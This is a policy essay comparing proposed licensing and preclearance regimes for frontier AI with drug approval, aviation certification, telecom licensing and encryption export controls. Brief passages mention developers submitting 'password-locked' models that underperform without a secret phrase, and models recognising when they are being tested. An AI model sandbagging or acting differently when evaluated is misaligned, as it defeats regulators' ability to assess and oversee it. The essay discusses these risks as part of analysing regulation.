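Daniel Carpenter, who led the 2008 study, also wrote a paper with Carson Ezell on whether approval would suit frontier AI. According to Salvador, they see some advantages. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has good reason to be honest with an agency whose approval it will soon need again. An approval agency also usually demands more evidence than the company would otherwise gather. Both effects might be even stronger in AI, because a leading model soon becomes outdated.

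But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI has the "large samples and well-defined risks" with which approval has worked. The FDA can draw on decades of data about how drugs hurt people, but no comparable record exists for AI. They also warn that regulators may assume future harms will be no worse than past ones, which they call the Lucretius problem. And the number of AI companies might grow too large for an agency to handle.

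Salvador takes the more hopeful view and sets out a complete approval scheme, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. An imaginary agency, the Federal AI Administration, would control a series of gates:

1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only models above 10^26 operations go further.
2. The agency authorises training after checking the model's design, the security of the data centre, the safety measures and the developer's forecast of how the model's abilities will grow.
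3. During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model against that forecast. If the model improves much faster than expected, the agency can pause training. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on a list of safety requirements and a plan for testing each one.
4. The developer runs the tests, and the agency repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. If the model meets every requirement, the agency approves its release for specified uses.

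Much of the planning happens while the model is still training, to reduce delay at the end. The agency would also keep some powers after release. *Certified Safe* grades the obstacles from "shallow" to "deep", and several of the deepest concern things that drug regulators can take for granted: a defined product, a defined harm and a valid test.

### A defined product

A drug has a fixed formula, and the FDA can tell whether a company is selling the one it approved. Even so, it was not always easy to decide what counted as a new drug. Smith explained in 1956 that a familiar drug could become "new" again if a company changed its coating, dose or use, or combined it with another old drug. The test was whether the change raised a real question of safety.

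AI models change more often and in less visible ways. Developers retrain them to fix faults, and new software around a model can give it abilities it lacked when the agency tested it. Under Salvador's scheme, a developer would tell the agency about retraining and repeat some of the tests, usually without taking the model off the market. The agency would also need to know that the model on sale was the one it had examined. A developer could submit a "password-locked" version, which performs badly unless the user enters a secret phrase, or secretly use an unapproved copy inside the company. Salvador considers such evasion a deep problem, and suggests protecting whistleblowers and finding technical ways to verify how a developer trained its model.

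The computing threshold would be hard to keep at the right level. Salvador expects few companies to need approval, because training at the frontier is so expensive. But the same report cites a forecast that matching the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, at a cost of over $150 million, would cost about $1 million by 2028. The agency would have to keep raising the threshold to avoid too many applications, but keep lowering it to catch dangerous models trained more efficiently. A threshold based on tested abilities would avoid this conflict, but nobody can apply one before training.

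### A defined harm

Some aircraft and space launch rules set exact figures that an engineer can check a design against. One aircraft rule sets the minimum angle at which a twin-engined plane must be able to climb after take-off, and another requires each emergency light to last ten minutes after a crash landing. For commercial space launches, the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast must not exceed 0.0001.

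Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable list. California's SB 53 defines the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent, but not how likely a disaster has to be before a model is too dangerous to release. Salvador would list ways a model might cause harm and write requirements for each. Salvador concedes that regulators might miss unfamiliar dangers, or how two minor faults combine into a serious one. A long, specific list could then give a false impression of safety.

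This objection is weaker than it looks, because drug approval has never depended on an exact definition of safety. "Safety is a relative term," Smith wrote, and the FDA approved some drugs it knew were dangerous because they could save lives and no safer treatment existed. An AI agency could make similar judgements. The harder problem is who bears the risk. A drug might harm the same patient it might cure, whereas an AI model may benefit its users and expose everyone else to a catastrophe. Weighing that benefit against that risk is a political decision, and it would be better for Congress to make it than for an agency's scientists.

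### A valid test

In a controlled drug trial, researchers measure the outcomes that matter by counting how many patients recover and how many fall ill. They cannot ethically run an experiment to count how many pandemics a model would help to cause. Evaluators instead have to measure an ability that might contribute to one, such as explaining a laboratory procedure, and then estimate how much a real attacker would gain from it. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

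Developers could also cheat on the tests. Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion in 2021 to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about its 737 MAX aircraft. Salvador wants the agency to repeat some tests without telling the developer which, and to build a private collection of tests. Those measures would make cheating harder, but the results would still be poor evidence if the tests themselves were poor.

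An agency also needs people who can run the tests. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it examined were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation.

The lack of a valid test matters more under preclearance than under any lighter instrument. A voluntary tester can publish an uncertain result and leave the decision to the developer. An approval agency that followed the 1962 rule would have to refuse any model whose tests failed to show it was safe, which at present might mean every frontier model. To avoid that, the agency would probably accept weaker evidence, and the public might mistake its approval for a guarantee. Salvador agrees that better tests must come first and lists them as one of three urgent tasks, along with deciding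 what a model must achieve to be ready for release and improving methods of detecting large training runs.

Approval could still start with a narrower requirement, that a data centre adequately protect a model's weights from theft by ordinary criminals. Inspectors can check this using methods that security specialists already know. It is clear what the requirement protects and what harm it is meant to prevent, and the tests for it are at least reasonable. A refusal also need not be final. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "release gate" at which an unsatisfied regulator could ask for more tests, further training or stronger safeguards before deciding again.

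### How long may officials stay silent?

The First Amendment's protection of free speech might require an American preclearance law to limit how long the agency can stay silent. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which block speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films. It held that censors must, within a short, fixed period, either grant the licence or go to court themselves.

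Whether this would apply to AI depends on what counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. Even if a court decided that releasing a model was speech, they expect an approval system to survive as long as it gave developers enough procedural protection. They advise regulators to specify what developers are entitled to and when in the process each entitlement begins.

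A law could address these concerns without treating the agency's silence as approval. For example, it could give the agency 90 days to decide and allow the developer to go directly to court on the 91st. The model would stay off the market in the meantime, but the agency would have to explain the delay.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would force developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before selling them. The bill is weaker than this summary, which makes it sound like preclearance.

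Section 4 of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over any materials the department requests. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would test models for risks including loss of control, deception and usefulness to terrorists or foreign adversaries, and send each developer a formal report.

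The bill makes testing compulsory and backs it with a ban on firms that refuse to take part, but it sets no standard that a model has to pass and doesn't require the department to approve anything. On the most natural reading, a developer that joins the programme and answers every request may release its model if the department then says nothing for three months. It could release the model even after a terrible report, because under the bill the department only recommends ways of containing the risks.

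The bill doesn't define "participate," so the department might argue for a stricter reading, in which a developer has not participated until the tests are finished. Silence from the department would then hold up the release, even though the bill gives officials no deadline and no grounds for refusal. A court would have to decide, and it would no longer have to defer to the department's interpretation.

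Another problem is that the bill would give the department 90 days to set up the programme but would not delay the ban to match. Read literally, it would stop companies from releasing any covered model until the programme opened, because they could not take part before then. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to delay the ban.

The senators left real approval for later. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan with recommendations on certification and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's last recorded action is its referral to committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A larger draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office has a part with the same section headings. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, by contrast, is a preclearance bill.

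### China's filing system

China has run something close to preclearance for public AI services since 2023, though it calls the process "filing". The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

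Filing an algorithm is preclearance in practice for generative services, although the written rules describe notification. Under those rules, which date from 2022 and to which the measures refer, a company files within ten working days after its service begins, and the regulator then has 30 working days to register a complete file. But the regulator examines generative services before they open to the public, and a company that has heard nothing keeps its service closed. Baidu, for instance, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, once officials had cleared a first group of services. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

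China's system also has the three things missing from an American "FDA for AI". The product is a public service, the harm is mostly forbidden content, and the test is set out in a 2024 technical standard. A company must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from subverting state power to discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

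Regulators can process hundreds of services this way because the test barely covers dangerous abilities. A chatbot that declines every forbidden question may still be able to help someone make a biological weapon if they get past its safeguards. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could run its most powerful model internally for months without filing anything.

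## Licensing as a continuing permission

An agency deciding whether to clear a product can judge it only on what is known at the time. The agency may later discover a danger it missed, or changed circumstances may make an acceptable product dangerous. A licence lets the agency respond in either case, because the holder keeps its permission only while it meets the terms.

Suppose a regulator licensed an AI model that runs on its developer's servers. The licence might require the developer to run a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and to let inspectors check that it works. The developer would also have to tell the regulator whenever someone found a way round the filter. The regulator could then suspend the licence until the developer repaired the filter, and revoke it if the developer couldn't. The licence might also bar the developer from selling the model's weights to another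 company without permission, because the regulator had assessed only the developer's security.

US law protects licence holders from losing their permission abruptly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally warn the holder in writing and give it a chance to correct the problem before suspending or revoking a licence. The agency can skip this step if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A holder that applies for renewal on time also keeps its old licence until the agency decides. If the agency falls behind, new applicants therefore have to wait while existing holders can keep operating. If Congress wanted AI licences to expire every year so that developers had to test their models again, it would need to change the renewal rule, because a backlog would otherwise let old models stay on the market without being retested.

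### Firms, activities, products and auditors

People who propose "AI licensing" may want the government to license a company, a type of work, a single model or the people who check it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for instance, would license auditors but not developers.

In 2023, two years before their testing bill, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that proposed licensing companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, each company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. An independent body could have audited companies that applied for a licence.

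| What the government licenses | Example outside AI | AI proposal | Effect of revoking the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | A bank | Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework | The firm must stop all its licensed business |
| An activity | Running a nuclear reactor | Salvador's scheme for authorising large training runs | The work stops, but earlier models may stay on sale |
| A product | A prescription drug | Approval of each frontier model | That model comes off the market |
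| An auditor | An accounting firm that audits listed companies | FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers must find another auditor |

A licence for the whole firm suits companies that change their models every few weeks, because they don't need a new approval each time. But revoking it would shut down everything the company sells, including harmless products, so officials might hesitate to do it. Product licences would let officials remove one dangerous model and leave the rest, though they would have to examine every model separately.

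### The public interest standard in telecommunications

American telephone companies have needed a licence of this kind since 1934. Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier may not operate a line until the FCC has found that "public convenience and necessity" require it. The FCC can attach any conditions it thinks that standard requires.

The standard is very broad. The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) explains that the Supreme Court has given the commission considerable discretion in applying it, and that the commission looks at all the circumstances of each case. One factor is whether a company's foreign owners raise concerns about national security, law enforcement, foreign policy or trade. The FCC gives weight to the security agencies' views on those questions but makes its own decision.

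For domestic service, the FCC still requires carriers to have a licence but no longer requires them to apply for one. In 1999 it gave every carrier "blanket authority" to operate lines within the United States. It could have stopped enforcing section 214 for these services altogether, but it chose blanket authority because this removed a barrier to new companies while letting the FCC withdraw permission from any one of them. It had already revoked one company's authority in 1998 for repeatedly "slamming" customers, or switching their phone service to a new provider without their consent.

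European regulators can also bar a telecoms firm that didn't need permission to start, but normally only after serious or repeated breaches. The FCC can revoke an authorisation that no longer serves the public interest, even if the company has broken no rule. An AI law could copy the blanket licence by giving every developer permission at the start and letting an agency revoke it. Developers wouldn't have to wait for approval, and the agency would have more power than under a notification law. But it would still act only after release, too late to prevent harm that a model causes on its first day.

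### How China Telecom Americas lost its licence

The FCC first authorised China Telecom's parent company to carry international calls in July 2001. In 2007, when the group reorganised the ownership of its American business, the FCC made its consent conditional on a letter of assurances to the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. In the letter, the company promised to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to Americans' communications and records, and to tell the agencies about important changes. Because the transfer required consent, the government was able to add conditions six years after the original grant.

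By 2020 the government's main worry had shifted from terrorism to Chinese cyberattacks, according to the D.C. Circuit ruling that later settled the case, *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). A Chinese law that took effect in 2017 also required companies to cooperate with state supervision of their cybersecurity. In April 2020 several federal agencies recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom (Americas)'s authority.

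The FCC asked the company to show why revocation proceedings shouldn't begin. The company answered with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits. The FCC opened full proceedings that December, received another 62 pages of argument, and issued its order in November 2021. The company then had 60 days to stop its licensed services.

In the order, the FCC revoked the company's domestic and international authority because keeping it no longer served the public interest. It also terminated the international authorisations on a separate ground, that the company had wilfully broken two of the five promises in the 2007 letter. Conditions are of little use when the regulator can neither trust the holder nor check what it does. The commission considered adding stricter ones and decided that they wouldn't help, partly because it found that the company had not been candid or reliable.

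The D.C. Circuit refused to pause the order while it heard the case, S&P Global (2021) reported. In December 2022, it rejected the company's argument that the FCC was speculating about what might happen. The company hadn't disputed that the Chinese government ultimately owned it, or that it had the technical means to disrupt and misroute American traffic. The court relied only on the unclassified evidence and held that either of the FCC's grounds was enough to support the order. It also held that written submissions were a sufficient hearing, and that the company had no right to examine the government's evidence through discovery, to a live hearing before a neutral judge, or to a further chance to comply.

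The government won the China Telecom case without showing that the company had ever attacked anyone. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to license dangerous AI, because a regulator concerned with catastrophic risk has to be able to act on a danger before it causes harm. But the key facts about China Telecom were unusually clear. An AI developer would probably dispute both what its model can do and how much that adds to the risk, and a court might then expect more than an exchange of written arguments.

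The case was also slow. The company kept operating for about 21 months between the agencies' recommendation and the deadline for closing the service. China Mobile never started operating, because the FCC had turned it away in 2019 over similar concerns (D.C. Circuit, 2023). A regulator can keep a company out much more easily than it can remove one. An AI licence would therefore need a power of suspension that officials can use within days, before the full case is heard.

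### What drug companies owe the FDA after approval

The FDA's approval of a drug is also closer to a licence than to a one-time clearance. Thalidomide, the sedative that Frances Kelsey held up in 1960, has been available in the United States since 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, but under strict conditions. Doctors and pharmacies have to enrol in a special programme, and women who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Without the power to set such conditions, the FDA would have had to choose between putting unborn children at risk and denying leprosy patients the drug.

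In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale. The agency can now require a company to run new safety studies, order it to change a label, and impose restrictions like those on thalidomide. It can also withdraw an approval after offering the company a hearing.

Withdrawal can take years, as it did with Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature births. The FDA approved it in 2011 on early evidence, on condition that the manufacturer complete a larger trial. The results, from about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. Of the women given the drug, 11.0 per cent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those given a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and doctors could still prescribe the drug until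 the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress shortened this procedure and allowed the FDA to require that a company have its follow-up trial under way before it gets an early approval. Since 1962, the health secretary has also been able to suspend an approval at once if a drug is an "imminent hazard", and hold the hearing afterwards. Secretaries have hardly ever used this power. The best-known case is the 1977 suspension of phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

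An AI agency might reasonably approve a model for a limited group of users on condition that the developer finish certain tests by a certain date. Makena suggests that the permission should lapse automatically if the model fails the tests or the developer doesn't complete them on time. Otherwise officials have to build a case for withdrawing the permission while the model stays in use, and the developer gains from every month of delay.

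### Licensing proposals in 2023 and 2024

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate committee an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, probably the most influential early paper on the subject. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

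The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly once they are public. It called for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were doing, and for a way to make companies comply, such as licensing. A government might require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. The standards would also have required developers to watch for new information about a model's risks after release and respond to it.

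A narrower plan, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced it on 19 December 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

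The office would have designed a test for developers to run. The test would have compared a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat with and without the model. The developer would then have sent the office the results, with notice that it wanted to release the model. The office could have started a review, which it would have had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. If it found that the developer had not reduced the risks enough, it could have prohibited the release. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

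Despite the heavy penalty, this was review rather than licensing. A developer didn't need approval, and the office had no power to revisit a model it had let through. The bill didn't explicitly require a developer to wait for the review to finish. It banned only the release of models that the office had already prohibited, and left timelines to later regulations, so a developer could have argued that it was free to launch the day after sending its notice. The bill also didn't cover internal use or loss of control. It expired with that Congress about two weeks after its introduction.

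### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had already called for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies to evaluate and report risks.

The bill goes further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, as under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues call the result "a full-on licensing regime".

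The bill is preclearance under the definitions used here, because it requires approval before release. It would also count as licensing only if it let the regulator attach lasting conditions to an approval and suspend or revoke it. Hashim and colleagues don't make clear whether it would. They say that the government could block dangerous models, but not whether this includes models already on sale. They also don't describe the thresholds for coverage, the safety standard or the route of appeal, so it would be premature to call the bill stricter or weaker than drug approval.

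The licensing standard will matter most. A rule like the one for drugs, which counts unclear evidence against the company, might keep every frontier model off the market. The test in the 2024 bill was instead whether developers had sufficiently mitigated specific risks. A regulator could apply that test, though with a lot of discretion. A developer could normally challenge a refusal in federal court even if the bill didn't create its own appeal process.

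If the regulator has few experts and usually accepts the conclusions of private evaluators, the evaluators will in effect decide which models reach the market. The rules on who hires, pays and can dismiss them would then be as important as the rules for developers.

The bill has no Republican sponsor. Schiff, like the sponsors of the other two bills, will have to reintroduce his in January if it doesn't pass before then, but his party will then control both houses.

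### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

Licensing has often kept competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines until Congress deregulated them in 1978, also granted certificates based on "public convenience and necessity". Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and granted none. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, warned that licensing would leave the most powerful AI models in the hands of a few companies and governments.

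The airline board asked whether the market needed another airline, which invited existing carriers to argue that it didn't. An AI regulator that considered only safety would have no reason to hear that argument. It could still favour large companies by accident, because a long set of tests costs a start-up about as much as it costs Google. A high threshold for coverage would exempt most small developers. The 2024 bill used such a threshold and stated that new rules should not "bar new entrants".

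Some thresholds are easy to evade, but a large company could not have escaped the heavier duties in the July FRONTIER Act by splitting itself up. Those duties depended on a company's spending on AI over 36 months, including spending by its affiliates, according to the summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026). However, a spending threshold exempts a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Today, the cost of training at the frontier keeps out far more companies than a licence would, but that reply to Howard will get weaker as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls.

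A related worry is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For this reason, Altman's support for licensing made many people suspicious. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders to ensure that the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards.

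Their demand is sensible, but it wouldn't prevent capture by itself. An agency without its own experts may adopt standards that the companies drafted. The 2024 bill addressed this by requiring the office to have staff with expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and by letting it hire up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil service rules on appointment and pay. Voluntary schemes can be captured too. Under the Joint Commitment, for example, companies choose their own auditors. But a captured licensing agency would do more damage, because it could keep out competitors as well as be lenient with the companies it licenses.

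### Political favouritism

A president could use a licence to punish opponents. In September 1972, Richard Nixon predicted privately that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television stations' licences. Within months, groups that included some of his supporters challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both licences, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* that defending them had cost more than a million dollars. A licensing system can therefore put pressure on a company even if the agency eventually decides correctly.

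The risk would be greater for AI if the law used a standard as broad as the "public interest". Both the 2024 bill and the MONITOR Act put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure. An official who wanted to please the president could delay one company's model for an extra month and find a technical reason for it.

The best protection is a narrow standard, with officials required to publish the tests, explain each refusal publicly and defend it in court. Supporters of a statute can fairly add that politics can influence decisions without one too. The federal testing framework of 2026 remains unpublished, and Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is unclear even which models the framework covers. A company that suspects unfair treatment under a secret framework has much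 less to show a judge than China Telecom had.

### Licences for open weights

A licence gives the regulator continuing control over a hosted model but little control over open weights, because the people who download the weights never held a licence.

One answer is to license publication of the weights separately. A developer might get a licence to host a model for a year and have to apply again before releasing the weights. By then the regulator would know how people had used and misused the model. The 2024 bill counted open-source release as deployment and gave it the same 90-day review as a hosted service, even though a mistake about open weights would be much harder to correct.

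Licensing is also hard to enforce against foreign developers. The 2024 bill covered any model "accessible to users in the United States", so on paper it applied to weights that a company published abroad. The Attorney General could have asked an American court for an order, but a developer with no staff or property in the United States would have had little reason to obey it. A regulator could put more pressure on American cloud companies that host such a model than on its developer. That would keep the model from many ordinary customers, but not from someone running a copy on their own machines.

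## How export controls on encryption moved from licences to notices

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The software is as easy to copy as the weights of an open model, but in the early 1990s the US government required a licence for almost every export of it. Over the next 30 years, officials replaced most of those licences with reviews and then with notices. Most people who publish encryption code today don't have to tell the government anything.

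### The control list, the licence and the exceptions

The United States controls exports of "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code. A company looks up its product's code and its customer's country to find out whether it needs a licence. If it does, BIS and other agencies judge the application case by case, and the export is unlawful until they approve it. BIS can attach conditions to a licence and later suspend or revoke it, so this is licensing under the five-question test. The company doesn't need approval to sell the same product to American customers.

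A "licence exception" is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence, as long as the exporter meets conditions that can range from a 30-day wait to a yearly report. By writing an exception, BIS can replace the licence application with a review or a notice without removing the licence requirement from the regulations.

Published material is generally exempt from export controls. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, counts software or technical information as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from an open library or a public website. Some published encryption software is still controlled, as are computer files that a machine can use to make a gun.

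An export can also happen inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer at its office in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India, called a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.13 Export*, the rule covers technology and source code (the version of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the version that a computer runs). A foreigner who only glimpses a controlled item hasn't necessarily received its technology, according to a 2016 BIS rule cited in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

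BIS can write to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, even if the control list didn't require one. Lawyers call these "is informed" letters. The government doesn't publish them, and it has used them fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). In August 2022, for example, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell two of its most advanced AI chips to China, and BIS published general restrictions that October. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring licences for its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

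A letter of this kind can immediately impose a licensing requirement on one company that previously had no duty at all. That makes it useful in an emergency, but competitors with similar products may face no restriction, and outsiders can't easily check the government's reasons.

### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s, most encryption software was on the US Munitions List, along with missiles and tanks, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The government worried that foreign adversaries and criminals would use strong encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies and police.

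The rules also applied to academics. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper explaining it. The department replied that he would need a licence for both. Since foreigners might attend a lecture or read a website, Bernstein feared he couldn't even teach his own work without permission.

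From 1992, software companies could export weaker encryption more easily, as officials quickly approved many mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days by trying keys on more than 100 computers. By 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in under three days. A limit on key length was simple to apply, but faster computers soon made the permitted products too weak to be worth buying. The computing thresholds in AI laws also go out of date.

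In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Exporters still needed a licence for every country except Canada. But Commerce was more sympathetic to them, and it let companies sell 56-bit products abroad for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a spare key.

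Commerce also kept controls on published encryption software. The government said it controlled such software for its "functional capacity" to encrypt, not for any information it conveyed, and this explanation remains in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*. As a result, anyone could send a printed book of source code abroad, but posting the same code on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners out.

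### Is source code speech?

Bernstein sued the government in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on his speech. The trial judge agreed that source code was speech and, in December 1996, held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, 1996) that the munitions licence was an unlawful prior restraint. Bernstein then had to make the same argument against the new Commerce rules, and won again.

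The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld his victory by two votes to one in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. She found that the export rules required permission before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

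Those safeguards come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland*, the 1965 film-licensing case. The Supreme Court limited how long a censor could hold up a film before going to court, required a prompt court decision, and made the censor prove that the Constitution didn't protect the film.

Under the encryption rules, officials had 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could appeal within the Commerce Department, which only had to answer within a "reasonable" time. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that after that appeal, an exporter could get a court hearing only by claiming a breach of a constitutional right, as Bernstein had.

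The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003, after the government said it wouldn't enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. Later courts may find the opinion persuasive but don't have to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. He wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Commerce told him he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code but would need a licence to export the same code electronically. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it.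 The court did not decide whether the old rules were lawful, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the relaxed ones.

*Junger* is the more useful precedent for regulators because, under it, code can be speech and still be regulated. Mark and Scher find that courts have often upheld rules on code since then because the rules targeted what the code did rather than the ideas it expressed. In 2001, for instance, an appeals court in New York upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs.

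### A 30-day review in 2000

In January 2000 the Commerce Department replaced most encryption licences with a one-time technical review. Under the *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000), written by the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), a company sent officials a description of its product. Thirty days after officials received a complete request, the company could sell the product, whatever its key length, to almost any foreign customer except a government, unless officials had told it otherwise. Officials could pause the 30-day period if a company failed to answer their questions, and exports to the seven countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism remained prohibited.

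The review was also milder than most, as its stated purpose was to decide which rules applied to a product, "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". Sales to foreign governments generally still needed a licence, unless they were of widely available retail products. A company could later lengthen the keys in an approved product without another review if an executive certified in a letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed. An AI developer would find it much harder to certify that an update had changed only one ability.

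Public source code moved straight from licensing to notification. The author had to e-mail the government a copy of the code or its web address by the time of posting, but didn't have to wait for an answer. Commerce estimated that sending the notice would take five minutes. People who later downloaded and used the code didn't have to report it, and the author wasn't responsible merely because someone in a banned country might download it.

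The White House had announced this policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory in the Ninth Circuit. The ruling probably added to the pressure, but software companies had been complaining for years that they were losing foreign sales, and Commerce mainly cited the needs of business to justify the change. It is hard to say how much the courts contributed to the reform.

### Notices in 2010, and fewer of them in 2021

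After ten years of reviews, BIS decided it was spending too much effort on ordinary products. In June 2010 it dropped the 30-day wait for less sensitive products. A company could instead register once, by answering seven questions online, and begin exporting as soon as the system issued it a number. Each February the company sent in a list of the products it had exported the year before.

*Encryption Export Controls* (2010), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), compares this registration to "a bulk license for the company's products". In practice it was notification, because the company classified its own products and needed no official's approval, though BIS could ask for technical details afterwards. BIS argued that the change would reduce paperwork, help American companies compete, and improve national security by letting officials concentrate on the products that mattered. In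 2016 it abolished the separate registration but kept the yearly report.

In 2011 BIS also stopped controlling mass-market encryption programs that people could already download freely. It reasoned that this would have "no effect on export control policy" because the software was, by definition, available to anyone (Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011)).

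The e-mailed notices for public source code lasted another ten years. Before March 2021, code published online often remained under export control until its author sent the e-mail, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption*. A programmer who had never heard of BIS could therefore break export law by posting a program. BIS ended the duty except for "non-standard cryptography", which mainly means secret or home-made methods that no recognised standards body has approved. It also dropped yearly reports for many mass-market products. BIS expected these changes to cut e-mailed notices by 80 per cent, JD Supra reported.

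| Period | Most commercial products | Public source code |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | State Department licence | State Department licence |
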